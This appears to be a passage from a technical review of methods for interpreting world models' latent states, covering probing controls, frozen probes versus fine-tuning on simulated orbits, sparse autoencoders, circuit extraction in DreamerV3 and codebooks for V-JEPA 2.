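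World models have no words, so the control needs adapting. IRIS comes closest to having them, since its image tokens belong to a fixed vocabulary, so each token can be given a random number. For continuous latents, one could divide the screen into a grid and give each cell a random value. A probe that predicts those values well could also have memorised the ball's coordinates cell by cell.

Probes need a separate control for elapsed time. The score in Breakout rises as the game goes on, so a probe could predict it fairly well from a latent that only tracks elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where the position of a hidden state in the text partly predicts its label. One of its two controls gives every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among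 states at the same position. In Breakout, the second control would exchange scores between episodes at the same time step. If the probe does equally well after the exchange, it is relying on elapsed time.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's design, which assigns each word a fixed random label, creates an artificial task for which the best model is a pure memoriser. This criticism is fair if selectivity is supposed to measure what a network represents. It matters less if the aim is to choose between two probes with similar scores, because the probes' capacity to memorise is then what one wants to know.

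### Reporting uncertainty

Frames from the same episode are correlated, so error bars that treat 100,000 frames from 1,000 episodes as independent observations will be far too narrow. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) instead uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related episodes. The bootstrap draws groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, then recomputes the score. Vakalis repeated this 4,096 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

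That interval covers one trained world model. Training with a different random seed may produce latents that are organised differently, so a claim about an architecture needs several runs. Several checkpoints from a single run do not count as replications. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four models for each condition.

### A worked case: IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong, using 10,000 frames per game and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The linear probes were ridge regressions with λ fixed at 1. The nonlinear ones had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. For Breakout the R² values at the best layer were:

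| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
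| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The near-perfect results are the least interesting because a linear probe reads the paddle's position almost as well from raw pixels (R² of 0.9989) as from IRIS (0.9994). The IRIS result therefore shows only that the model preserves this information. The same is true of the score. Without the raw-pixel row, these results would look like the paper's best findings.

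IRIS makes the ball's horizontal position much easier to read. The probe recovers it from IRIS with an R² of 0.85, but the same probe fails on pixels. The size of the gap means less than it seems to, though, because the probes appear to overfit. Shuffled labels should give an R² of about 0, but they give about −0.5. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, while each fold leaves only 8,000 frames for training. The random model's −1.14 for the paddle is also suspicious, since random weights would not normally erase something so easy to see. Tuning λ separately for each row would probably bring the worst baselines up to about 0, and the raw-pixel score for the ball might rise further.

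Zhang does not mention keeping each episode within a single fold, so neighbouring frames may have leaked between folds. The baselines went through the same cross-validation and still scored below zero for the ball, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole 0.85. The small error margins, such as ±0.006 for the 0.85, describe variation between folds, not between separately trained models.

The layer-by-layer results show that most of what the probe found in IRIS comes from the tokenizer, which compresses each frame before the transformer receives it. The tokenizer's output already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball, and the ten layers of the transformer, which predicts the future, only raise this to between 0.84 and 0.85. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time, but notes that single-frame probes cannot fully test this. Probing the transformer for the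 ball's velocity, or for its position in the next frame, would be a better test.

DIAMOND's denoising network narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again. Linear R² for the ball is as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rises to 0.81 at the bottleneck and falls again afterwards. In one late stage, the linear probe scores −0.27 but the nonlinear probe scores 0.91, so someone using only a linear probe there would wrongly conclude that DIAMOND no longer represented the ball.

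Both models did better in Pong, with linear R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, perhaps because Pong has no bricks to confuse with the ball. Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found, and the predictions changed.

### Which part of a DreamerV3 state to read

DreamerV3 offers several candidates for the probe's input at each step, and they are not interchangeable. Vakalis tested six of them on four checkpoints, with 2,048 starting states for each, to see whether a probe could recover the current values of two task-related coordinates accurately enough to pass thresholds fixed in advance. The checkpoints are labelled by a setting called the query-loss scale.

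| Part of the state | Scale 1 | Scale 4 | Scale 16 | Scale 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior logits, centred | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Posterior probabilities | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sample zₜ | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mode (most probable classes) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Deterministic state hₜ | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| hₜ and zₜ together | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

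Logits are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all 32 logits of one variable leaves its probabilities unchanged, and centring removes that arbitrary constant.

The sample fails because it keeps only one class. If the posterior assigns 60% to one class and 40% to another, the exact balance may indicate where an object lies between two positions, and the sample loses it. Averaging many samples did not reliably fix this in a follow-up on four further runs. No number of samples up to 1,024 passed for both coordinates in every run, while the exact logits passed in all four. A likely reason is that averages of samples approximate probabilities, and a linear probe can hardly tell very small probabilities apart. Among 32 classes, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another with 1 in 100,000 look almost the same as probabilities and will rarely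 appear in 1,024 draws, but their logits differ by 2.3.

These failures occurred with one kind of probe and one set of thresholds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used nonlinear probes to decode positions well from DreamerV3 on simpler tasks. A probe on the logits may also read information that the actor and prediction heads get only in rough form, because they receive only hₜ and the sample zₜ.

### Physics by layer in V-JEPA 2

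The choice of layer also matters in a deep encoder. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 encoders of three sizes, and of VideoMAE-v2, a video model that learns by filling in missing pixels. One task was to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones in which, for example, an object vanishes. The videos in each pair are identical up to a single frame, so colour and texture don't reveal which one is impossible. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near the 50% chance level in the early layers, jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through, peaked in the middle and declined towards the output.

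To find out which quantities were involved, Joseph and colleagues simulated a ball rolling in 8 directions at 7 speeds from 7 starting points, 392 videos in all. Speed was readable from the first layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the one-third mark. Before that point, a probe could not read direction from single image patches, though a probe on the average over all patches did moderately well. The result can therefore also depend on whether the patches are averaged first.

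They also found that detection of shuffled video frames improved sharply at that depth, while object counting and image classification did not, which ties the transition to the order of events. To test how spread out the representation of direction is, they trained a probe for direction, removed the component it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until probes fell to chance, which took about 40 to 50 rounds at the one-third mark. The weights of a single probe therefore identify only a small part of what the encoder holds about direction.

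Later results disagree about the depth. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) finds the information easiest to read in middle-to-late layers. On one of its benchmarks, V-JEPA 2's score rises from 51.56% at a quarter of the model's depth to 86.31% at the final layer, with no decline towards the output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) presents its results as consistent with the one-third finding, but they hardly support a jump. Accuracy was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, a difference smaller than the variation between folds. The best layer evidently depends on the task and the data, so finding it requires probing every layer.

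These are encoders of passive video. Their results may not carry over to world models that take actions.

### Probing for memory

A probe can also test whether a model's latent state retains information about things no longer in view. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the standard early example, Memory Maze, which was built for this purpose. The model receives a first-person view as it moves through a random maze, and the probe must predict the layout of the whole maze from the latent state. Only the second half of each 1,000-step episode counts toward the score, because the latent state can't contain the layout until the model has explored the maze.

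| Accuracy on wall layout (%) | 9 × 9 maze | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average layout | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Current image only | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| RSSM, state reset every 48 steps in training | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| RSSM, state carried over in training | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Model trained directly on the layout | 99.7 | 88.5 |

In the large maze, the best RSSM reached an accuracy of 80.5%, while the average layout alone gives 78.3%. It closed 10% of the gap between the average-layout baseline and a perfect score, compared with 69% in the small maze. The row for the current image is another baseline, since accuracy up to that level requires no memory. Even the model trained on the answers reached only 88.5% in the large maze, so part of the shortfall may be due to the architecture or the probe. The best RSSM did retain some information about object positions there, with a squared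 error of 33.8, compared with 56.2 from the current image.

Pasukonis and colleagues found linear probes too weak, so they used a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and also gave it the agent's position and orientation. A probe that large might have reconstructed the maze by itself. This is less likely because extra layers helped little, and the same probe on an untrained RSSM did barely better than predicting the average layout.

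### Probing for changes and velocities

A planner compares the outcomes of different actions, so it needs changes in the latent state to track changes in the world. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes that predict the change in a quantity, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, from the change in the latent, zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. For each task they used 20,000 pairs of consecutive steps, split by trajectory. They report the correlation r between predicted and true values, which, unlike R², is unaffected by errors of scale and offset.

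In Two-Room, where an agent moves between two rooms, a linear probe on LeWorldModel gave r = 0.950 for position but only 0.765 for the change in position. Delta-JEPA, a variant trained to recover the agent's actions from latent changes, scored 0.998 for position and 0.992 for the change. A nonlinear probe raised LeWorldModel's score for changes to 0.958, so most of the information was present, but a linear probe could not fully recover it.

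Delta-JEPA has an advantage on this test because it was trained to recover actions from latent changes. An action in Two-Room is essentially a movement, so that training task is nearly the same as the test. The advantage can disappear for things the agent does not control directly. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the linear scores for the block's change in location were 0.966 for LeWorldModel and 0.927 for Delta-JEPA. For the fingertip of a two-jointed arm, they were 0.507 for LeWorldModel and 0.359 for Delta-JEPA.

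Changes in position are harder to decode than positions because they can be much smaller than the probe's errors. Suppose a ball's position has a standard deviation of 50 pixels and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 11 pixels, which gives an R² of about 0.95. If the errors at successive frames are independent, the difference between two predictions has an error of about 16 pixels, four times the movement of a ball that travels 4 pixels per frame. Errors in neighbouring frames often partly cancel, so the error in the difference is usually smaller than this, but a high R² for position still doesn't guarantee a high R² for velocity.

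*Frozen in a Frame* tested linear probes on four released LeWorldModel checkpoints. They got an R² of about 0.94–0.98 for position and just below 0 for every velocity. The paper also tried predicting velocity from the true position, which is a control worth copying. This reached an R² of about 0.08 for two of the velocities, so a probe score of that size would have been no evidence that a latent contains velocity.

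The encoder's design explains why the probes failed on single frames. Their failure on the latents of two or three consecutive frames is more surprising, since differences between frames reveal motion. The test environments may be partly responsible. Push-T as released has maximal damping, so objects barely coast, and in the two-jointed arm task random forces change the velocity in less time than the interval between frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded velocities much better, but they used other data and models with a recurrent memory or three frames of context.

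### What high and low scores justify

If a ridge probe clearly beats its controls on new episodes, it is fair to conclude that this part of the latent state contains the quantity in a form that a linear readout can recover. This conclusion applies only to situations like those in the test episodes. In three TD-MPC2 runs, Vakalis could read the current task quantity from states that a trained policy visits but not from states reached by random actions. When only a large nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is still present, but the probe itself may have converted it into the form it outputs. Neither result shows that the transition or the actor uses the quantity.

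A low score shows only that this probe failed on these activations. The penalty may need tuning, the encoding may be nonlinear, or the information may be in another layer or another part of the state. If the error is small in physical units, R² may be low because the quantity hardly varies in the test data.

A probe's failure to find a quantity is much stronger evidence that the quantity is absent when the same pipeline succeeds on something else. In *Frozen in a Frame*, the high scores for position show that the recordings, the split and the probes all worked, so they don't explain the failure on velocity. The evidence is strongest when there is also a reason for the absence in the model's design, such as an encoder that never receives more than one frame. Without such a reason, a researcher can report only that probes of a stated kind and size did not find the quantity.

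## Frozen probes or fine-tuning: two tests that disagree

The probes described so far read a model whose weights stay fixed, or frozen. They can show that a latent state contains a planet's position and speed, but a model may contain both without having learned the law of gravity. Some researchers therefore fine-tune the model (train it further on a small new task) and examine how it generalises from the new examples. On simulated planetary orbits, frozen probes and fine-tuning have given opposite answers.

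### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset never settles what to predict for new inputs, so every learning system favours some ways of filling the gaps over others. This preference is its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using inductive bias to test what a model has learned. If a model has learned that orbits depend on masses, positions and velocities, its predictions on a new task should depend on them too, even after very few examples. One of the researchers similarly said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that a model needs a world model to adapt to any possible task.

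Their test, the inductive bias probe, requires the researcher to say what the true state is. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The procedure is:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move lists leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other move lists.
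4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Because the labels are random, there is no right answer for an unseen board. The probe therefore measures agreement between predictions:

- R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
- D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB.

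Their Othello transformer almost always predicted legal moves, yet it scored only 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. The same network with random starting weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network tend to rely on the board when fine-tuned, although frozen probes had recovered the board from Othello-GPT. The fine-tuned copies tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting legal moves requires no finer distinction.

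A network with a low score may still have learned something about the board. In a separate test with far more labels, the pretrained transformer learned to identify which player had more tiles, reaching 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

For the orbital experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

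They then fine-tuned copies on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the true state. The outputs here are numbers, so the probe computes a distance for each pair of inputs:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = average over datasets D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The researchers computed the same distances for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer's distances should rise and fall with the oracle's, but they matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

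A more concrete test used Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the gravitational force between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces along eight planets' orbits, the transformer predicted the remaining forces badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 9,000 two-body systems with varied masses, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions, an automated search for a short formula that fits them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's law.

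The same search recovered the correct law in all five samples when applied to an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states, so the labels and the search were good enough to find it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different data.

### The reply: fine-tuning changes the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning alters the representation it is supposed to measure. If the transformer had encoded the force and fine-tuning overwrote it, the result would look the same as if the force had never been there. Their alternative, PhyIP, works as follows:

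1. Freeze the model and record its activations hₜ.
2. Fit a linear probe, ŝₜ₊₁ = Whₜ + b, that predicts a physical quantity s at the next time step. W and b are the same at every step.
3. Test the probe on conditions outside the range of the model's training data, such as new cooling rates in a gas.
4. Apply symbolic regression to the probe's predictions, and test the resulting formula on those conditions too.

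They also derive a bound on the error of the best such probe when it predicts Δs, the change in the quantity over one step:

E‖Whₜ − Δsₜ‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the model's prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, Δt is the time step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. K measures how sharply the quantity's dependence on the state changes from place to place. It is 0 for a linear quantity such as momentum and large for gravity close to a star. So a linear probe should work well if the model predicts well and K is not too large.

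Internò and colleagues also infer that the probe will fail if the model predicts badly, but that doesn't follow from an upper bound. Their results don't follow this rule either. In a simulation of a red supergiant star, one network had a prediction error of 0.09 and a probe error of 26%, while another had a lower prediction error of 0.05 but a probe error of 95%.

They repeated the orbital experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force, on 50 test sets outside the training range:

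| Method | Average error (%) | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| PhyIP: one linear probe on frozen activations | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 81.5 | 0.05 |

Their main evidence is the contrast between 0.91 and 0.05. They also looked for damage inside the fine-tuned model. The weights of its deeper layers had changed by about 10%, and the activations there differed greatly from the originals. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed about the same.

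### How strong is the reply?

The experiment shows that fine-tuning can give a much worse reading than a frozen probe, but damage to the representation may not explain the whole gap. The frozen probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories, while every system in the fine-tuning data had the same star mass. Last-layer fine-tuning normally leaves the earlier layers unchanged, yet it also scored well below the frozen probe, so the choice of layer or data probably matters. Fitting the frozen probe and the fine-tuned copy on the same data would separate these explanations.

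Narrow data also can't explain the five wrong laws, because Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass in that experiment. The faulty formula that Internò and colleagues show for the fine-tuned model is one of those five.

The frozen probe also doesn't recover Newton's law cleanly. The best formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and it lacks the product of the two masses. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the frozen activations contain a lot of information about the force, but the formula only weakly supports the claim that they encode the law.

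The energy law also needs careful interpretation. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe's predictions of internal energy had a correlation of 0.83 with the truth, and symbolic regression gave E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P. But the pressure P is one of the model's inputs, so the model only had to preserve it. A linear probe on the raw inputs had a correlation of only 0.32, but it had to learn separate weights for every grid point, while the PhyIP probe used the same weights everywhere. With shared weights, a probe on the raw inputs could have read the current energy directly from the pressure.

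Fine-tuning the whole model did little harm in this simulation, with a correlation of 0.81. So whether fine-tuning damages a representation seems to depend on the task and the data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a related distinction between new tasks that let a network reuse its features and tasks that may require new ones.

The supernova simulation is the best evidence for caution about fine-tuning. All the base models predicted the simulation poorly, and PhyIP's probes for energy never reached a correlation above about 0.2, though more flexible probes on frozen activations scored higher. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the average error fell from 140% to 18%. The fine-tuned model had most likely learned the energy from the new labels, so its success is weak evidence about what the base model had learned. This is a false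 positive, whereas the orbital dispute is about a possible false negative. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same labels would help to detect such false positives, and Vafa and colleagues used this control for Othello.

### Later evidence

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained transformers on orbits around a fixed star, then used linear probes on the frozen activations to recover the gravitational force and the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit. When the transformers took the last 100 positions as input, the probes' R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse parameters and about 0.9 for the force. With only the last two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse parameters.

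The model with the longer input also forecast better. It apparently fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and extended it, as in Kepler's geometric description of orbits, which doesn't require calculating forces. A probe could still recover much of the force, because in these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position. A correlation of 0.91 (an R² of at most 0.83) is therefore compatible with a model that never uses the force.

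Liu and colleagues also probed the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, and could recover coordinates from its input embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. They call this a fatal obstacle to computing gravity, which overstates the problem. Later layers can combine the embeddings nonlinearly, and the transformer could hardly forecast as accurately as it does without precise positions.

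*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the case for frozen probes. Its orbital transformers were about the same size but were trained on 100,000 systems, not 10 million. Linear probes for acceleration had a normalised error of about 0.99, where 1 is roughly the score of a constant guess. One model forecast positions with less than a third of another's error, but linear probes recovered acceleration from it no better. Good prediction evidently doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the force.

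Christou and colleagues compared two models that scored about the same with frozen probes but differently after fine-tuning. One model had an extra training objective that linked changes in its activations to the planet's movement. The frozen probes predicted the direction of acceleration poorly for both models, with a cosine of 0.22 without the objective and 0.21 with it (1 means the right direction and 0 means no relation). After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the cosine was 0.37 without the objective and 0.54 with it. The fine-tuning comparison used one pretrained model of each type, and results varied widely between orbits, so it needs repeating.

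### What each test measures

As of early December 2026, Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct answer to the criticism. They anticipated part of it in their original paper, where they argue that activations may support many different readouts and that a probe can't show which of them the model uses. That objection also applies to PhyIP. Its tests outside the training range make a lucky correlation less likely, but they don't show that the model's predictions depend on the probed quantity.

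While a frozen probe measures what is available in the model as it stands, fine-tuning measures what the model generalises from when it learns something new. That result also depends on the labels, the learning rate and the length of training. Running both on the same data is more informative than choosing between them:

| Frozen probe | Fine-tuned copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information is available, and new learning may build on it |
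| Succeeds | Fails | Fine-tuning ignored the information or damaged it |
| Fails | Succeeds | The copy learned the quantity from the labels, or the original encodes it nonlinearly |
| Fails | Fails | Neither test found the quantity |

Probing the fine-tuned copy again helps explain a result in the second row. If the force is still readable there, fine-tuning did not make use of it. For the third row, an untrained network and a nonlinear probe are the useful comparisons. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) used nonlinear probes on the image model DINOv3 after linear ones did badly on the most intense cases in its benchmark. The nonlinear probes also did much worse on those cases, so the weakness was probably in the representation.

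### World models used for control

The orbits and gas flows in these experiments evolve without an agent. A world model for control must also predict the effects of actions, and neither the inductive bias probe nor PhyIP has yet been tested on that. For a pole on a cart, the labels could be the acceleration each push produces. The data should include different pushes from the same state, or the probe could predict the acceleration from the state alone.

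The frozen test is more suitable for an agent already in use. DreamerV3's actor, for example, takes as input the latent states that the current weights produce, and a fine-tuned copy would produce different ones. Fine-tuning is more relevant if the developer plans to retrain the world model, for instance on a robot with a heavier arm. The full inductive bias probe needs 100 fine-tuned copies, which is manageable for LeWorldModel, with its 15 million parameters, but would take a lot of compute for a large video model.

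An agent also may not need the general law. A world model that has learned how one pole swings can be good enough to balance it, much as fitting ellipses is good enough to forecast orbits. Knowing the general law matters when the pole's length or mass changes, so those are the conditions to vary in either test.

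## Inspecting a latent state without labels

Frozen probes and fine-tuning need a quantity chosen in advance, so they can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A probe for the ball in Breakout doesn't show whether the world model also tracks which bricks the ball can reach. Sparse autoencoders, circuit extraction, codebooks and picture decoders don't need a labelled quantity, but they rest on assumptions about how the latent state is organised, and a person still has to interpret the results.

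### Sparse autoencoders

Any one frame of a game contains only a few of the many things that can occur in it. A sparse autoencoder relies on this to split an activation into parts. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the latent space. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes without known labels. Using one takes four steps:

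1. Record activations x from many episodes.
2. Train an encoder, f = TopK(ReLU(Wx + c)), and a decoder, x̂ = Df + b, to minimise ‖x − x̂‖².
3. For each feature, collect the frames that activate it most and look for what they have in common.
4. Test that description on new frames, and change the feature to see whether the model's predictions change to match.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Other versions let any number of features be active but add a penalty, λΣ|fⱼ|, to the loss. Some constraint of this kind is necessary because the dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, so many different dictionaries could otherwise rebuild the activations perfectly. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the constraint. In DreamerV3, the memory hₜ is the obvious place to apply the method, because the sampled zₜ is already sparse,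 with 32 ones among 1,024 entries.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on two encoders that do not take actions as input: DINOv2, an image model applied frame by frame, and VideoMAE, a video model. The encoders represented each image patch with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder's dictionary had 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as a flat surface or a hand pushing something off a table.

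The main failure was flicker. A feature for a hand pushing an object could be active in frame 3, absent in frame 4 and back in frame 6. The hard cut-off causes this, because a tiny change in the picture can push a feature from 64th place to 65th, which sets it to zero. Anyone using such a feature to track an object would think the object had vanished. Dokme and Vishwanath measured flicker by the correlation between a feature's activity in one frame and the next. They also trained a linear probe to recognise 174 kinds of action from the features.

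| DINOv2 features | Reconstruction R² | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| Standard, smoothed over time afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1 |
| Trained for consistency over time | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Same, with grouped features and tuned for consistency | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

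The last two rows add a loss term that rewards similar features at the same place in neighbouring frames. This reduces flicker but worsens the reconstruction. In a world model it could also smooth over real sudden changes, such as a bounce.

The gain in action accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. When Dokme and Vishwanath fixed the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder, accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a learned decoder. The learned decoder did reconstruct activations averaged over each clip better, with an R² of 0.910 compared with 0.578 for the random one. Without that averaging, the standard dictionary's R² was only 0.454. Because more than half of the variance was missing from its features, failing to find a feature for a ball would not show that the encoder ignores balls.

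Scores for how clearly each feature represents one thing can also mislead. The usual score uses the encoder under study to measure how similar the clips that activate a feature are. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 this way and DINOv2's about 0.36, but both scored about 0.68 when similarity was measured with a third model, CLIP.

Dokme and Vishwanath then zeroed the features with the largest weights in the action probe. In the dictionary trained for consistency, zeroing ten features cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random ones had no such effect. They conclude that a few features carry most of the signal. But zeroing 100 features left accuracy at 16.1%, higher than after zeroing ten, so part of the drop must come from the probe's weights no longer suiting its input. Retraining the probe without the ten features would show how much information only those features carried.

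The method did worse on LeWorldModel, which does take actions. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli trained a dictionary of 768 features on 15,000 encoder activations from Push-T, a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, only two tracked it more than anything else, while the other three mainly tracked its horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Switching off all five changed other quantities more than the block's vertical position. Dictionaries trained on single image patches reconstructed the activations with an R² of 0.97–0.99 but still gave no clean way to move the block, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are separate.

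According to orikabeli, the likely reason is that the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so neither the encoder nor the dictionary has to separate the two. This explanation is plausible but untested. Retraining LeWorldModel on frames in which the arm and block are placed independently, as the post suggests, would test it.

Some quantities may not suit a dictionary. Joseph and colleagues found that the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 is spread across so many dimensions that pushing along a few of them does little to steer it. A sparse autoencoder might split such a quantity among dozens of features, none of which looks like "direction" by itself.

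One alternative is to train the world model with sparse latents from the start, as *LpWM* (2026) does with a joint-embedding model. The set of active latent units indicates the type of dynamics the system is in, and their magnitudes give the continuous state within it. On Push-T, with predictors of intermediate capacity, this model's planning success was up to 57% higher than that of LeWorldModel, which has dense latents. This approach requires training a new model, so it can't be used to inspect an existing one.

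A dictionary is hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features it should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues therefore propose testing sparse autoencoders on language models trained on chess and Othello games, where the features can be listed from the board. Mazes allow a similar check. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues found features for the connections between maze cells, and these matched what they had found separately by studying attention. Such agreement between independent methods is better evidence than a set of frames that look alike. Changing the features also predictably altered the transformer's route through the maze.

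### Circuits in DreamerV3

Circuit extraction searches a network's weights for a small subset that can do a given job without the rest. In a common form, each weight θᵢ gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

L(m ⊙ θ) + λ Σ mᵢ.

Here L is the loss on the task when each weight is multiplied by its mask value, and λ is the penalty for keeping a weight. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 and tests the reduced network again.

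*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025, NeurIPS workshop) describes a differentiable search for the circuits a DreamerV3 agent uses to store memories and act on them. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. Sobotka also used these circuits to guide gradient-based edits of the agent's behaviour, which succeeded 90% of the time on average.

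The circuits emerged early in training, and applying them as masks improved undertrained models. The undertrained weights may already have contained the skill, with other weights interfering with it. But choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so the mask may have supplied part of the skill. The same doubt applies to circuit extraction in general, because a search for high performance can find a subnetwork that the original model never relied on. Running the search on a network with random weights would measure what a mask can achieve without learned weights. Deleting the circuit from the full model would test whether the model needs it.

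Circuit extraction doesn't need labels for the contents of the latent state, but it does need a score that the circuit must preserve. The circuit omits anything in DreamerV3's memory that doesn't affect that score, including information an inspector might want. Finding a small circuit also doesn't explain how it works, since 0.16% of a model with 12 million parameters is still about 19,000 weights. The 90% success rate suggests that circuits are useful for changing an agent, although a full evaluation would also count the unintended changes each edit causes.

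### Codebooks for V-JEPA 2

A codebook replaces each continuous latent vector with one of a small number of symbols. IRIS has one built in, its vocabulary of image tokens. A codebook can also be added to a finished model, as Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, did with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder:

1. The encoder turns a clip of 16 frames into 1,568 vectors of 1,024 numbers, each covering a small patch of the picture over two frames.
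2. A trained projection reduces each vector to 256 numbers and scales it to length 1.
3. The nearest of eight codebook vectors gives the patch its symbol. During training, each codebook vector moves towards the average of the vectors nearest to it.
4. The most common symbol among the 1,568 stands for the whole clip.

Liu trained the codebook on 48 clips of five actions and compared the symbols for three pairs of actions. All three comparisons were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. Yet the most common symbol for every action was number 5. Nearly all archery clips received it, as did about 90% of bowling clips and 70% of marching clips.

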